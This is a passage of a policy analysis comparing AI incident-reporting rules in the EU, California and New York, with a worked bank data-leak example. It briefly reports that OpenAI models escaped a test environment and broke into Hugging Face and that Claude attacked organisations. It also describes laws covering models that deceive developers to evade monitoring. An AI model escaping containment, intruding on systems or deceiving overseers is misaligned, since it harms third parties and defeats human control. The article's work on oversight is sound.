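Sidhu and colleagues set out what counts as a serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition, like the OECD's, requires actual harm, so it would not have covered EchoLeak.

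The European Commission's *Article 73* normally gives a provider at most 15 days to report. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". A provider that doesn't yet know the cause can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

The reporting period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If an employer noticed a serious incident on day 1 and told the software's maker on day 11, the maker might have only about five days left to report it. Contracts between the two should therefore set a much shorter deadline for passing on warnings.

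Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Security teams usually want to change a faulty system immediately. They can avoid most of the conflict with this rule by switching the system off, saving a complete copy and notifying the authority before they experiment with fixes.

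### Why most of these duties start in December 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties on logging, cybersecurity and monitoring by deployers. These duties now apply to stand-alone systems such as recruiting software from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The legislators said the delay was mainly because technical standards were late and national governments were slow to set up the necessary authorities.

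The postponement does not mention Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter of the Act and have formally applied since August 2026. But both concern only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems have been postponed. In practice, monitoring plans and incident reports will therefore probably become compulsory when the other duties do.

Firms are also waiting for the Commission to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan. If it publishes them on its deadline of 2 September 2027, firms will have three months to use them. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

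Many older systems will be exempt for longer, because a system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. A firm could therefore keep its recruiting system exempt by launching it in November 2027 and avoiding major design changes afterwards. The exemption might discourage security improvements that require a redesign, such as separating strangers' text from private data.

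### Duties for the most capable models

Separate rules already apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, its provider must test it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it poses across the EU, and protect the model and the servers that run it. The provider must also track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

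Article 55 sets no deadline in days. Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does, though the code is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The first report is due within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The firm then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* notes that the Commission issued a matching form in November 2025.

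The five-day category includes theft of the model's weights, so firms that follow the Code may have to report some events before anyone is visibly harmed. Measure 3.5 also calls for firms to keep monitoring a model after release, for example through user feedback and bug bounties.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office usually supervises the system too. It can then inspect the company's offices, order it to preserve data, and charge it daily penalties until it cooperates. When the model and the system come from different companies, a national authority normally supervises the system.

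The first case to test these powers may concern models that escaped during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027. In the summer, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

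According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews, the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the companies may still have failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. Even a clear ruling on that question might do little to clarify how closely a firm must watch a model that customers are using.

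### A data leak at a bank

Suppose a European bank builds an assistant on another company's model to answer questions about accounts and help decide who gets a loan. At 10 a.m. on a Monday, the bank learns that the assistant has shown 40 customers other people's balances and addresses.

The bank can see which customer asked each question, which records its software retrieved and what appeared on the screen, so it knows whose data leaked. The model provider may have the prompts and answers, but it has no list of which accounts each customer is allowed to see, so the leaked answers would look normal to it. If the bank rents the model through Amazon Bedrock, the model provider doesn't see the conversations.

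The bank's logs can help locate the fault. If they show that the bank's software put customer B's record into customer A's prompt, the bank caused the leak. If only A's record went in and B's balance came back, the fault may lie with the model provider or the cloud company, for example in servers that mixed up two requests. The bank can't examine those servers, so it has to ask the companies for their records. It should do so quickly, because the model provider may delete its copy after 30 days even if the bank keeps its own for six months.

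| Law | Who reports to whom | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Bank to its financial supervisor | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, normally by 10 a.m. on Tuesday | The incident is major |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Bank to the data protection authority | By 10 a.m. on Thursday (72 hours) | The leak is likely to put customers at risk |
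| GDPR | Model provider to the bank | Without undue delay | The leak happened in systems where the provider handles data for the bank |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Bank to the national authority, normally its financial supervisor | Within 15 days | The assistant is high-risk and the leak is a serious incident |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Model provider to the AI Office | Without undue delay; usually 5 or 15 days under the Code | The model has systemic risk and was involved in a serious incident |

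The bank must also tell the affected customers if the leak puts them at high risk, for instance of fraud.

Whether the bank must file a report under the AI Act depends mainly on its assistant's role in lending. An assistant that assesses people's creditworthiness is normally high-risk, while one that only answers questions about balances probably is not. The bank may be able to classify its assistant as not high-risk if it concludes that the assistant does only minor preparatory work on loan applications. It would still have to register the assistant in an EU database, because Freshfields notes that the Omnibus kept that duty.

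The duty is narrower still for financial firms. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that they already report major technology failures under DORA, so they need an extra report under the AI Act only for incidents that affect fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions or privacy violations. The bank's leak could require this extra report, but a day-long breakdown of the assistant would not.

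If the leak happened today, the bank would probably owe no report under the AI Act, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply. It would still owe the two most urgent reports, due Tuesday and Thursday, which a bank prepared only for the AI Act would miss. The Commission has proposed extending the GDPR's 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and creating a single portal for such reports. Freshfields expects agreement on that separate package in the first half of 2027.

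### California and New York

American state laws on serious AI incidents apply to the developers of the most powerful models rather than to companies such as the bank. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Sidhu and colleagues explain that New York dropped an earlier definition of a "critical safety incident", which used thresholds such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, and adopted California's.

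| Rules | Who reports | Deadline | Can an event count before anyone is harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider of the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Model provider | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Under the Code, some security breaches |
| California | Developer of a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Yes, some deception by the model |
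| New York, from January 2027 | Developer of a frontier model | 72 hours | Same definition as California |

California's definition of a reportable incident covers catastrophic harm, and death or injury caused by stolen weights or by loss of control over a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. Developers must therefore report some warning signs that the EU's definition leaves out.

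In other respects California's law is much narrower. The bank's leak would not count, because nobody died or was injured, although state data-breach laws would normally require an American bank to notify its customers. The break-in at Hugging Face might not count either, unless the model had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. A model provider that sells in Europe and California needs to check each incident against both definitions, because either law may require a report that the other does not.

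### Burden, secrets and paperwork

Companies complain most about the burden of compliance. EU legislators partly agree, since the Omnibus says that late standards and authorities made the burden "heavier than expected". The bank might have to report one leak three times, on different forms and with different deadlines. The exemption for firms that already report under similar laws removes some of this duplication, and permission to send an incomplete first report makes the deadlines easier to meet. A single portal would help more. The complaint is stronger against duplicate forms than against reporting itself, because the bank has to investigate the leak anyway.

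Companies also fear exposing secrets or admitting fault. Participants in NIST's workshops said that much of the relevant information was proprietary. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under EU rules, the AI Office may use information it collects while supervising AI systems only to enforce the Act. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. This confidentiality protects the reporting company, but if one bank reports a leak, another bank using the same model may never hear of it. Other deployers will still depend heavily on voluntary disclosure.

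A more serious objection is that the rules may reward firms more for paperwork than for detecting attacks. A company can have a complete monitoring plan and six months of logs and still miss most attacks. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring after so many compliance failures. Firms may also disagree about which incidents count as serious, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) describes that threshold as hard to apply uniformly.

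Reporting deadlines make this worse because they depend on when a firm becomes aware of an incident. Suppose two firms each have 20 serious incidents in a year. The first has good monitoring and finds and reports 15, while the second finds and reports five. An authority that judged safety by counting reports would think the second firm was three times as safe.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) justifies reporting as an early warning of harmful patterns and a way to hold providers accountable. Early warning is a good reason to collect reports, but the definition of a reportable incident fits it poorly because it excludes near misses. Accountability is the stronger reason, since the Act also requires providers to actively look for problems and lets authorities inspect their records. Authorities can also compare a firm's reports with complaints from outside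 the firm. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

An authority could also ask each firm to run drills and report what share of the planted incidents its monitoring caught. The firm that found 15 of its 20 real incidents would probably score better than the one that found five. Neither the AI Act nor California's law requires firms to report this figure.
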